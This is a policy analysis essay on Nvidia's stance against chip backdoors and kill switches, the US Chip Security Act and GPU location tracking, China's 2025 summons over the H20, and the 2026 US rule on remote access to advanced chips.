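On 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a short blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which he denied that the company's chips contain any such features and argued that they never should. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over alleged security risks in its chips, and the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. Less than sixteen months later, Nvidia announced that some of its foreign customers would have to run software that shows where their chips are. Whether this reversed the company's position depends on exactly what Reber had objected to.

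### Reber's argument

Reber argued against hardware that can disable a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". He did not name a bill or mention location verification. He began by listing uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers. The list illustrates the danger, since anyone who can switch off a GPU can disrupt the machine that relies on it.

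His engineering claim is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, one component that can bring down a whole system. Security engineers try to avoid this through "defense in depth", layering safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A built-in shutdown control defeats this layering because the chip carries out any order with a valid signature, so a spy or corrupt employee who obtains the signing key needs nothing else. The same key might work on hundreds of thousands of chips. If the control is fixed in silicon, the maker can't remove it with an update after the key is stolen.

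This reasoning is sound about remote shutdown. The hospital examples are weaker, because the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act already covered only chips marketed for AI data centres, and an MRI machine is unlikely to contain one. Nvidia is also in an awkward position to make this argument, because its chips run only firmware that it has signed, so its signing key already carries some of the same risk.

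Reber also argued that nobody can limit secret access to people with good intentions. He pointed to Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in 2018. These processor design flaws let a program read data it should not be able to see, and governments and manufacturers worked together to close them. Reber thinks deliberate openings should be closed too, because anyone who finds one can use it. He cites the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, as a warning.

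Much depends on whether the control is secret. If Congress required it by public statute and engineers published its design, an attacker would gain nothing from discovering it and would have to steal the key or find a flaw. Attackers do steal keys, so the control would still be a danger, but a different one from an opening the user doesn't know about.

Reber holds that users must know about and agree to whatever monitors their chips. Defenders of kill switches sometimes point to phones, which their owners can find or wipe remotely. Reber rejected the comparison because phone owners choose and operate those features. Reber instead likened a GPU kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. The analogy works well against remote disabling and against a usage licence that somebody else can refuse to renew,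 but it fits a location check badly, because knowing where the car is doesn't let the dealer stop it.

Finally, Reber warned that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". This objection would hold even if the controls were perfectly secure. A foreign ministry choosing chips for a national data centre might worry less about hackers than about the US government ordering a shutdown, and that suspicion alone could send it to another supplier.

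Reber contrasted all this with the software that Nvidia does support, which handles diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and updates. Users know about that software, control it and can decline it, whereas a kill switch is hardware that somebody else controls and the user can't refuse. These features often go together, but they don't have to, since a company can make a piece of software compulsory. Reber's phone example shows that choice and control are what matter for location. He didn't object to phone finders, which report where a device is, because they are optional and the owner controls them. By that test, an optional location check was acceptable from the start.

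### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answered that they didn't want kill switches either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, quoted Reber's sentence about user-controlled software and argued that a timing check fits it, since the check can run as software and gives nobody power over the chip. The fund was right that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, but it went too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The relevant clause only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them. Reber's objection applied more strongly to the original texts of May 2025, which lacked the clause and ordered a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function.

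The fund's reply is also weak, because it describes the location software as "controlled by the chip's owner". An owner who must run the software to satisfy a federal rule may be able to see what it does but cannot decline it, and Reber's test required that the owner be able to do both. The bill also permits other methods, such as audits, which would let some companies avoid the software but not avoid checks altogether.

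### The claim that tracking might not work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". This objection differs from Reber's argument that certain controls would be dangerous, and is easier to settle with evidence.

There was already evidence against Nvidia's objection. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Engineers had also built working prototypes of the timing check on the H100.

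In a letter that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes, technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for the method to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. They had a reasonable point, because a prototype doesn't show that a method will work worldwide. They also pointed out that many data centres are air-gapped, or kept off outside networks, so a chip inside can't answer a server on the internet. The fund has a good answer to this objection, which is that the bill lets such sites use audits or company certifications. It calls the request for global validation a Catch-22, in which the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as proof that the method is untested.

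That is a fair criticism of an indefinite delay, but it doesn't show that a full-scale launch would go smoothly. Some problems, such as false alarms from faulty networks, may appear only when an operator is checking a great many chips. A pilot in a few countries would address most of this concern and would not take years. The association also represents other chip makers, some of which may have no equivalent of Fleet Intelligence, so a smaller firm might struggle with a rule that Nvidia could easily meet.

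In an account published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training, said that Nvidia's representatives had worked with him privately on the technical questions and had responded to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, the magazine judged that this went further than anything Nvidia had said in public.

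Foster's account is one politician's memory of conversations that Nvidia has not confirmed, and he wants the bill to pass. It is still easy to believe, because Nvidia had released a tool that does much of what location verification requires. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". If that quotation is accurate, Foster's report is less surprising than the headlines suggested. The report is strong evidence against the trade association's claim that such controls are "infeasible", at least for Nvidia. It barely affects Reber's post, since Reber never claimed that engineers couldn't build them.

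Foster also said that he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting these tools voluntarily. He said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This is much closer to what Reber warned about than anything in the Chip Security Act.

### Nvidia's commercial interest

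Nvidia earns money when it first sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up. To argue against the industry, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, who has said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The fund values the chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was about $130 billion. Smuggled chips would account for at most around 5 percent of that, and probably less, because the price in China includes the smugglers' markup.

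Nvidia has a larger interest in legal sales. Any check that slows an order, or gives a foreign government a reason to consider a rival supplier, could cost Nvidia more than it gains from smuggling. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking requirements could make American chip companies "less competitive". Nvidia presents this interest as the country's too. Huang (2026) argued in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

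According to Senator Warren, Nvidia has defended these interests in Congress. In the transcript that Decoding Fox News published as *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026), she accuses Huang of having "lobbied hard" to kill export provisions in the previous year's defence bill. A profit motive doesn't make Reber's security argument wrong, and independent engineers can judge it on its merits. The motive is a better reason to be cautious about any claim by Nvidia that controls are infeasible, because the company knows far more than Congress about what its chips can do.

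The same interest can also lead sellers to accept tracking. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance. But he said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get orders approved.

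### The announcement of 30 November 2026

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It said it would also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still there.

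At the time, the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. House lawmakers were due to question Huang the next day about Megaspeed and his relationship with one of its former executives. Bloomberg's reporters described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, as Stanciuc noted in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026).

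Nvidia has not backed a law on location checks. In the same release, it supported legislation to give the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access a firmer legal basis, but on smuggling it offered only to work with Congress and the administration.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In a May 2026 blog post that Martin summarises, Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence shows an operator all its GPUs around the world, monitors their health and cryptographically checks their integrity. Nvidia offers it free as a managed service, with open-source code. Customers can therefore inspect the software on their own machines, though not what happens to the data once it reaches the service. Being able to inspect the software is a real answer to any charge of spyware.

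Health monitoring can reveal more than a location check does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location reading is harmless compared with the data operators already record on each GPU's power use and temperature, since patterns in power use could expose a company's training schedule. A timing check would show outsiders roughly where a neocloud's chip is, but a requirement to run Nvidia's whole tool could also show them how busy the chip is. Nvidia's announcement does not offer neoclouds a version limited to location.

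The integrity check relies on attestation, which uses a signature from a key inside the GPU. A dishonest owner could alter the open-source monitoring software to report anything, since it runs on a computer the owner controls, but could not easily forge the signature. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H100, a chip from the older Hopper generation. If an H100 ran the software without attestation, an auditor would be relying largely on the owner's word. Hopper chips probably made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024, because Blackwell chips began shipping in quantity only at the end of that year.

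The neocloud sees the data first, and BIS can see the location records when it audits the neocloud. Nvidia presumably sees at least some of the data too, since it runs the service. The neocloud's customers, who rent the chips and whose work produces the readings, have no part in the arrangement unless their contracts mention it.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the time of the announcement. Nvidia has not said what share of its chips that is. By the estimate Tavenner quotes, smugglers took more than four times as many data-centre GPUs into China in 2024 and 2025.

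Nvidia has also left out more important details. According to Voltgrid News, it has not said when neoclouds must comply, which generations of chips the rule covers, what happens to an operator that refuses, or whether BIS will get data outside audits. Without a start date, the requirement is still a promise. Nvidia made it the day before Congress questioned its chief executive.

### Huang's testimony

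Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee in a three-hour hearing on 3 December (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman, opened by asking whether the country could trust companies like Nvidia with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

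In his written statement, Huang described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the software as a way for customers to monitor performance and had declined to discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. The software itself may not have changed much since then. Huang also wrote that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he committed Nvidia to sharing information with the US government. He took no position on the Chip Security Act, and wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

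Senators spent much of the hearing on Megaspeed, and the exchanges unintentionally made a good case for electronic checks. Huang said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports him saying that the inspectors had come to suspect Megaspeed was keeping them away from some of the boxes. He also testified that Nvidia had compared the inventory it found on site visits with its shipments and had found no evidence of diversion. In an exchange transcribed by Decoding Fox News, Senator Chris Van Hollen reminded him that he had claimed in October to have counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs.

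Huang's statements are compatible, since a customer might have had an innocent reason to keep a box closed. But an inspector who can't look in every box can't rule out diversion. Inspecting the hardware was also an enormous task. Van Hollen, citing Bloomberg, said that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, enough to buy about 130,000 H100s at roughly $283,000 for a server of eight. Attestation would have required a reply from each chip, so the chips in closed boxes would have shown up as missing replies. Nvidia would still have had to find out why those chips hadn't replied, but it would have known their serial numbers.

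### Did Nvidia keep to its distinction?

Nvidia's objection and its later adoption of tracking can be read as consistent. Reber objected to fixed hardware that lets an outsider disable a chip. Fleet Intelligence is software, its code is open, and nothing Nvidia has said about it suggests that it can slow or stop a GPU. An intruder in the service might learn where chips are and how heavily they are used, which would be a serious leak, but could not use that information to switch off a data centre. Nvidia could therefore require Fleet Intelligence everywhere and still truthfully say that its chips contain no kill switch.

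The other reading is that Nvidia stopped requiring the user's consent, which was part of Reber's distinction. He defended software features as "optional" and "controlled by the user". For a neocloud outside the United States, Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional, and its stated purpose is to help BIS and Nvidia check up on the operator. The neocloud will still know about the software, so the "knowledge" part of Reber's phrase "knowledge and consent" still applies.

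Nvidia could answer that a neocloud consents when it agrees to the terms of sale. Businesses often accept such conditions, and some American car borrowers sign contracts that let the lender fit a device that can stop the engine after missed payments. But that is uncomfortably close to Reber's example of the dealer with the parking-brake remote, and he plainly didn't think a signature would make the remote acceptable. Consent also means less when the buyer has few alternatives, and a neocloud whose customers have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform can't easily switch to another maker's chips. The argument from consent is weaker still if Nvidia applies the rule to chips that a neocloud bought before the rule existed.

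Each reading is right about part of Reber's post. His security argument still holds, because it concerned the power to command a chip, and Fleet Intelligence as described gives nobody that power. His argument from consent no longer holds for the companies the rule covers, so Nvidia can't credibly object to a location check just because the user can't refuse it. Nvidia can still oppose remote shutdown, compulsory licences and controls fixed in hardware without contradicting itself. But the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act requires neither shutdown nor changes to hardware, so the company has few objections of principle left to that bill.

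Nvidia has a practical reason to prefer its own scheme, which lets it choose which customers to cover, adjust the software when something goes wrong, and drop the requirement if it fails or Nvidia loses too many sales because of it. A federal rule would also bind its competitors, but would leave Nvidia less discretion. The difference is smaller for buyers. Under either arrangement, a cloud company in Jakarta would have to run American software and show the results to an American agency. If that damages trust in American technology, as Reber feared, the damage would be much the same whether Congress or Nvidia imposed the requirement.

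How Nvidia treats neoclouds that refuse to run Fleet Intelligence will show how much of Reber's position remains. If it only declines to sell them more chips, it is setting a condition of trade, and the chips they already have keep working. If it also withholds firmware updates, those chips will gradually become less secure. That would not be a kill switch, but Nvidia would be using its control over hardware it had already sold to make the owners comply, and they would have good reason to compare it to the dealer with the remote control.

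## China's complaint about tracking and remote shutdown

The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* noted that Nvidia published Reber's post in Chinese as well as English. The company's most pressing critic that week was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, which had summoned it on 31 July 2025 over the H20 chip. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, for Chinese customers to stay within US export limits. The regulator was worried that someone abroad could track the chip or switch it off. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and had allowed them again only about two weeks before the summons.

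### The summons

The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting materials, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC did not say publicly what those materials should be.

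The CAC gave two grounds. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, a call that the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked to Senator Cotton's bill, and American AI experts had supposedly disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The CAC did not name the experts, and it cited no test of an H20 and no case of one behaving suspiciously.

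A summons is a fairly mild step in Chinese law and, according to Geopolitechs, doesn't usually count as a penalty. The heaviest company fine Geopolitechs thought likely was 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a little more than the price of two H100s. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more dangerous for Nvidia. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. A similar review of Nvidia was possible, but the CAC had not announced one.

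Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use special signals to control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Officials had therefore linked the security concern to buying Chinese products before the CAC publicly raised the H20.

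### The evidence for the CAC's claims

The CAC's statement did not clearly separate three claims: that the H20 already contains tracking and shutdown features, that Nvidia could add them, and that US law might soon require them. According to the English version published by the state news agency Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the experts disclosed that the tracking and shutdown technologies "of Nvidia chips have matured". That could mean the chips have the features, or only that Nvidia knows how to build them.

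Nobody appears to have published evidence that the H20 contains hidden features. On the day of the summons, Nvidia said its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The most specific accusation came on 10 August, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, alleged that a hardware backdoor could shut Nvidia's chips down remotely. *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, mentions no proof.

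Outside commenters mostly doubted the accusation. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted it without endorsing it (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). A reader's comment below his post quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the CAC had given little detail. Another reader pointed out that a GPU relies on its host computer for networking, so a shutdown order would have to pass through equipment that the Chinese operator controls. A third suggested that anyone who believed the accusation could grind down a sample chip layer by layer and look for circuits that shouldn't be there.

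These are blog comments, but the last suggestion is a good one. China has laboratories that can examine chips, and a photograph of a hidden circuit would have been valuable propaganda. Nobody has produced one, which is some evidence against the accusation. It isn't conclusive, because a small dormant circuit among billions of transistors, or a deliberate flaw in the firmware, would be easy to miss.

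In August, officials wrote to Chinese companies about the H20 and in some of the letters asked whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). This is another hint that officials had no proof, since they would have had less need to ask if they had already found a backdoor.

Nvidia's denial covers remote access and control, but a timing check on a chip's location arguably needs neither. Nvidia later released Fleet Intelligence, but customers install it knowingly, so its release is not evidence that H20s were secretly reporting their positions.

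The claim that Nvidia *could* add such features is much stronger, at least for tracking. Calling tracking mature is only a slight exaggeration, because the timing check has working prototypes on the H100, the chip from which Nvidia derived the H20. Calling remote shutdown mature is a large exaggeration, because only a weak version, delivered as a firmware update, would have been easy to build. A Chinese operator could refuse the update, but would then also miss the security fixes that came with it. The suspicion is more natural because Nvidia made the H20 for China and could alter it without changing the chips it sells elsewhere.

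The public record best supports the claim about US law. The Chip Security Act was before both houses of Congress, and about a week before the summons the White House had recommended exploring location verification. A Reuters commentary in the Daily Star describes that recommendation as the trigger for the summons. Tang noted then that the bill had not moved since its introduction, but by December 2026 it was close to becoming law. The CAC was right about the direction of American policy on tracking, but its concern about shutdown had less basis, since no version of the bill has required a kill switch.

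American enforcement gave Chinese buyers another reason to be suspicious. In August, the Hoover Institution (2025) compiled a list of news headlines that included one about US trackers embedded in shipments of AI chips. A tracker hidden in a shipment is not a feature of the chip, but that is unlikely to reassure a buyer who finds one.

### Pressure on Chinese buyers

The day after the summons, news outlets around the world reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, had published a commentary entitled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* quoted its call for "convincing security proofs" from the company. The commentary did not run in the printed paper. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that it appeared on the paper's WeChat commentary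 account under the name of a young editor, Meng Fanzhe.

Bandurski thinks the difference matters because a formal commentary in the printed paper signals the leadership's agreed view, whereas Meng's was written to spread online. He calls it "an attack-dog tactic". If he is right, Meng's commentary shows that someone in the party wanted to pressure Nvidia, but it is poor evidence that the leadership had concluded the chips were unsafe.

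The official guidance mattered more to Nvidia's sales. Over several weeks, authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Bloomberg's sources said this was not an outright ban. But the CAC also informally told the largest technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop new H20 orders until a national security review was complete, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

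In September the CAC also told companies to cancel their tests and orders of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). By November, authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

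China relaxed its position slightly in January 2026, after the United States cleared exports of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese customs had at first refused to let the chips in. Later that month the government approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. The conditions were so restrictive that the buyers were not yet turning approvals into orders, a source told Reuters, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*.

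Deliveries to the mainland began only in August, nearly seven months later, under case-by-case import licences. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

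Sixteen months after summoning Nvidia, the CAC had apparently not published any outcome of its H20 inquiry. It took about seven weeks to announce that Micron had failed its review. The H20 case may have lapsed once attention moved to the H200. But leaving it open was also useful, because clearing the H20 would have removed a reason to avoid it, and condemning it would have prompted demands for evidence and awkward questions from companies that already owned the chips.

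### Security or industrial policy?

An alternative explanation is that the Chinese government used the security scare to help Chinese chip makers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using "regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market" large enough to absorb what Huawei could produce, while still letting companies buy H20s for their remaining needs.

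The timing gives this some support. By September 2024, before Cotton introduced his bill, officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 and had brought in energy-efficiency standards that it didn't meet. Their letters to companies in August 2025 asked why they needed the H20 when Chinese alternatives existed. Yuyuan Tantian complained that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which are objections unrelated to backdoors.

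National pride may also have played a part. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television in July that America wanted to sell China its fourth-best chip and get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The *Financial Times* reported that officials found such remarks insulting and responded by looking for ways to discourage purchases.

Officials' treatment of the H200 suggests more strongly that a kill switch was not their main fear. They approved hundreds of thousands of H200s after discouraging the H20. Reuters reported that Huawei and others had products to rival the H20 but still lagged far behind the H200. If officials had mainly feared a kill switch, they should have been at least as wary of the H200, which comes from the same company and the same generation of designs and would do more of a data centre's work. According to The Standard, officials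 had also discussed making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Buying a Huawei chip wouldn't remove a backdoor from the Nvidia chip beside it, although the buyer would still have a working chip if the Nvidia one stopped.

Some of the evidence points to a real security motive. The guidance was strictest for government and national security work, where a shutdown or leak would do most harm. Bloomberg compared it to China's earlier restrictions on Tesla cars and iPhones at sensitive sites. The rule that most H200s had to stay outside the mainland fits either a security motive or a wish to protect Chinese suppliers, since it kept foreign chips out of data centres in China and reserved those data centres for domestic ones.

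China's industrial policy and its fear of foreign control support each other. A government that fears foreign control of its computing needs domestic chips, and domestic chip makers need customers before their products can compete. Industrial policy seems to explain the details of the restrictions better, particularly which chips the government blocked and when, but that doesn't mean the fear was invented.

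It is hard to say how much the fear of tracking and remote shutdown reduced demand for Nvidia's chips. Cambricon's shares rose by their daily limit of 20 percent on news of the August guidance, so investors expected it to shift sales. In August Cambricon also reported revenue growth of more than 4,000 percent, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), but it did so only about two weeks after the news, too soon for the guidance to explain much of the growth. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 percent to zero by November 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by investingLive (2025). American export bans caused a good part of that fall.

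Chinese technology companies ordered two million H200s while the H20 accusation was still unresolved, which suggests that they weren't very afraid of a kill switch, or wanted the computing power enough to take the risk. Sales were limited mainly because the Chinese government refused to let the chips in. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026.

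### The sovereignty argument

The strongest form of China's argument is that no state should run critical systems on machines that a rival can watch or stop. This argument doesn't depend on finding a backdoor in the H20. A rival has leverage over a country whose power grid, banks and hospitals rely on such machines, whether or not it ever interferes with them. For example, if the US government could slow every American AI chip in China during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have to take that into account in every decision, even if no American official mentioned it.

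Remote shutdown would give the United States far more power than export controls already do. An export ban stops new chips from arriving, but the chips already in China keep working, and Chinese companies have years to find replacements. A shutdown order could disable the existing chips within hours.

This objection stands even if Nvidia acts in good faith, because the company has to obey American law. Reber could truthfully say in August 2025 that the chips had no kill switch, but Congress could still require one the following year. ThePrint describes a similar worry in Chinese online discussions that US export laws might allow hidden controls in restricted products.

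Nvidia has more or less conceded that a government has good reason to keep foreign chips out of its own systems. In its response to the August notices, quoted by Asia Times, it said that China had never relied on American chips for government operations, "just like the U.S. government would not rely on chips from China". If Washington can reasonably refuse Chinese chips on these grounds, Beijing can reasonably refuse American ones. The only remaining question is how many private systems count as critical.

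The argument is harder to apply to location checks. They can't stop a chip from working, and if they show that a large commercial data centre is near Shanghai, the US government learns little that it couldn't see in satellite photographs. A secret military site could keep its chips off the internet so that landmark servers couldn't reach them. China can still object in principle, even if the checks reveal nothing useful, because an American official needs its permission to inspect a data centre on Chinese soil, and a compulsory check over the internet would carry out part of that inspection without permission. The objection is weaker for smuggled chips, whose buyers broke US export law to get them, than for chips that the US government licensed for sale to China.

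By 2026 Chinese officials were complaining more broadly about trade. In July, after the move to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, Liu Chang, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, Chow reported. In the remarks Chow quotes, Liu didn't mention backdoors or kill switches.

China objected in similar terms in November, after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law to what people do in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect its "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global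 Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

China's plans for its own export controls weaken its general complaint about such controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A government that restricts its own technology on security grounds can still object to how far American rules reach, but it has a weaker case against export controls themselves. The proposal weakens China's objection to remote shutdown less, because refusing to sell a chip is different from selling it and keeping the power to turn it off.

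Nvidia can offer almost nothing that would answer the sovereignty argument. Opening the H20's designs to Chinese inspectors might show that the chip currently has no tracking or shutdown function, but the argument is about what the US government could order later, and Nvidia would still hold the key that signs the firmware. Giving that key to a Chinese body instead would answer much of the objection, but it is hard to imagine Washington licensing the export of such a chip.

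## Objections from other countries that depend on American chips

The Chinese government can steer its companies towards Huawei, but most other countries that want advanced AI chips have no domestic supplier, so they buy from Nvidia. A data centre company in Johor, Malaysia, may have bought its chips lawfully and may answer to Malaysian courts for how it uses them. Under the Chip Security Act, or Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds, it could still have to show an American agency where they are.

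Malaysians have no vote on American law, which is reason enough for their government to dislike these controls. A more practical worry is that the terms can change after the purchase. A company that has spent $300 million on 10,000 H100s can't easily return them if the US government later adds a condition. Such a condition would be much easier to enforce on chips that need renewed licences or can be shut down remotely. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department showed it was willing to add conditions to chips already delivered.

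### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The rule mainly targets chip rental. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that American law had until then allowed Chinese companies to rent top Nvidia chips by the hour in Thai or Malaysian data centres.

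An exporter now needs a licence, whatever the chips' destination, if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. That is less than 1 percent of what it takes to train a leading model. Data centres that operate as a unit count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across two buildings. Commercial recommender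 systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, are exempt.

A separate part of the rule names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, or to transfer them within one, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting duties. A seller could therefore need Washington's permission to supply a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, but not an American-owned one that operates under the same Malaysian laws.

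The rule also applies to chips that buyers already have. An operator whose chips arrived last year needs a licence if it now starts renting significant capacity to a Chinese company, and Morrison Foerster says this holds even if the operator took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. BIS can claim this authority because its regulations cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia remains subject to American law.

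BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system.

None of the changes listed in the November rule's summary adds a control to the chip itself. A location check can't show who is renting a chip, so data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. That is a larger intrusion than a location check, because a list of customers and their owners is commercially sensitive and a data centre's address usually isn't. A government that accepts the rule will find it hard to argue that a coarse location check goes too far.

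### Southeast Asia and Brazil

Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US chip rule. He was still asking American officials what the rule meant, particularly for data centres that serve third parties, and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once he had an official answer (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies needed clearer guidance and support.

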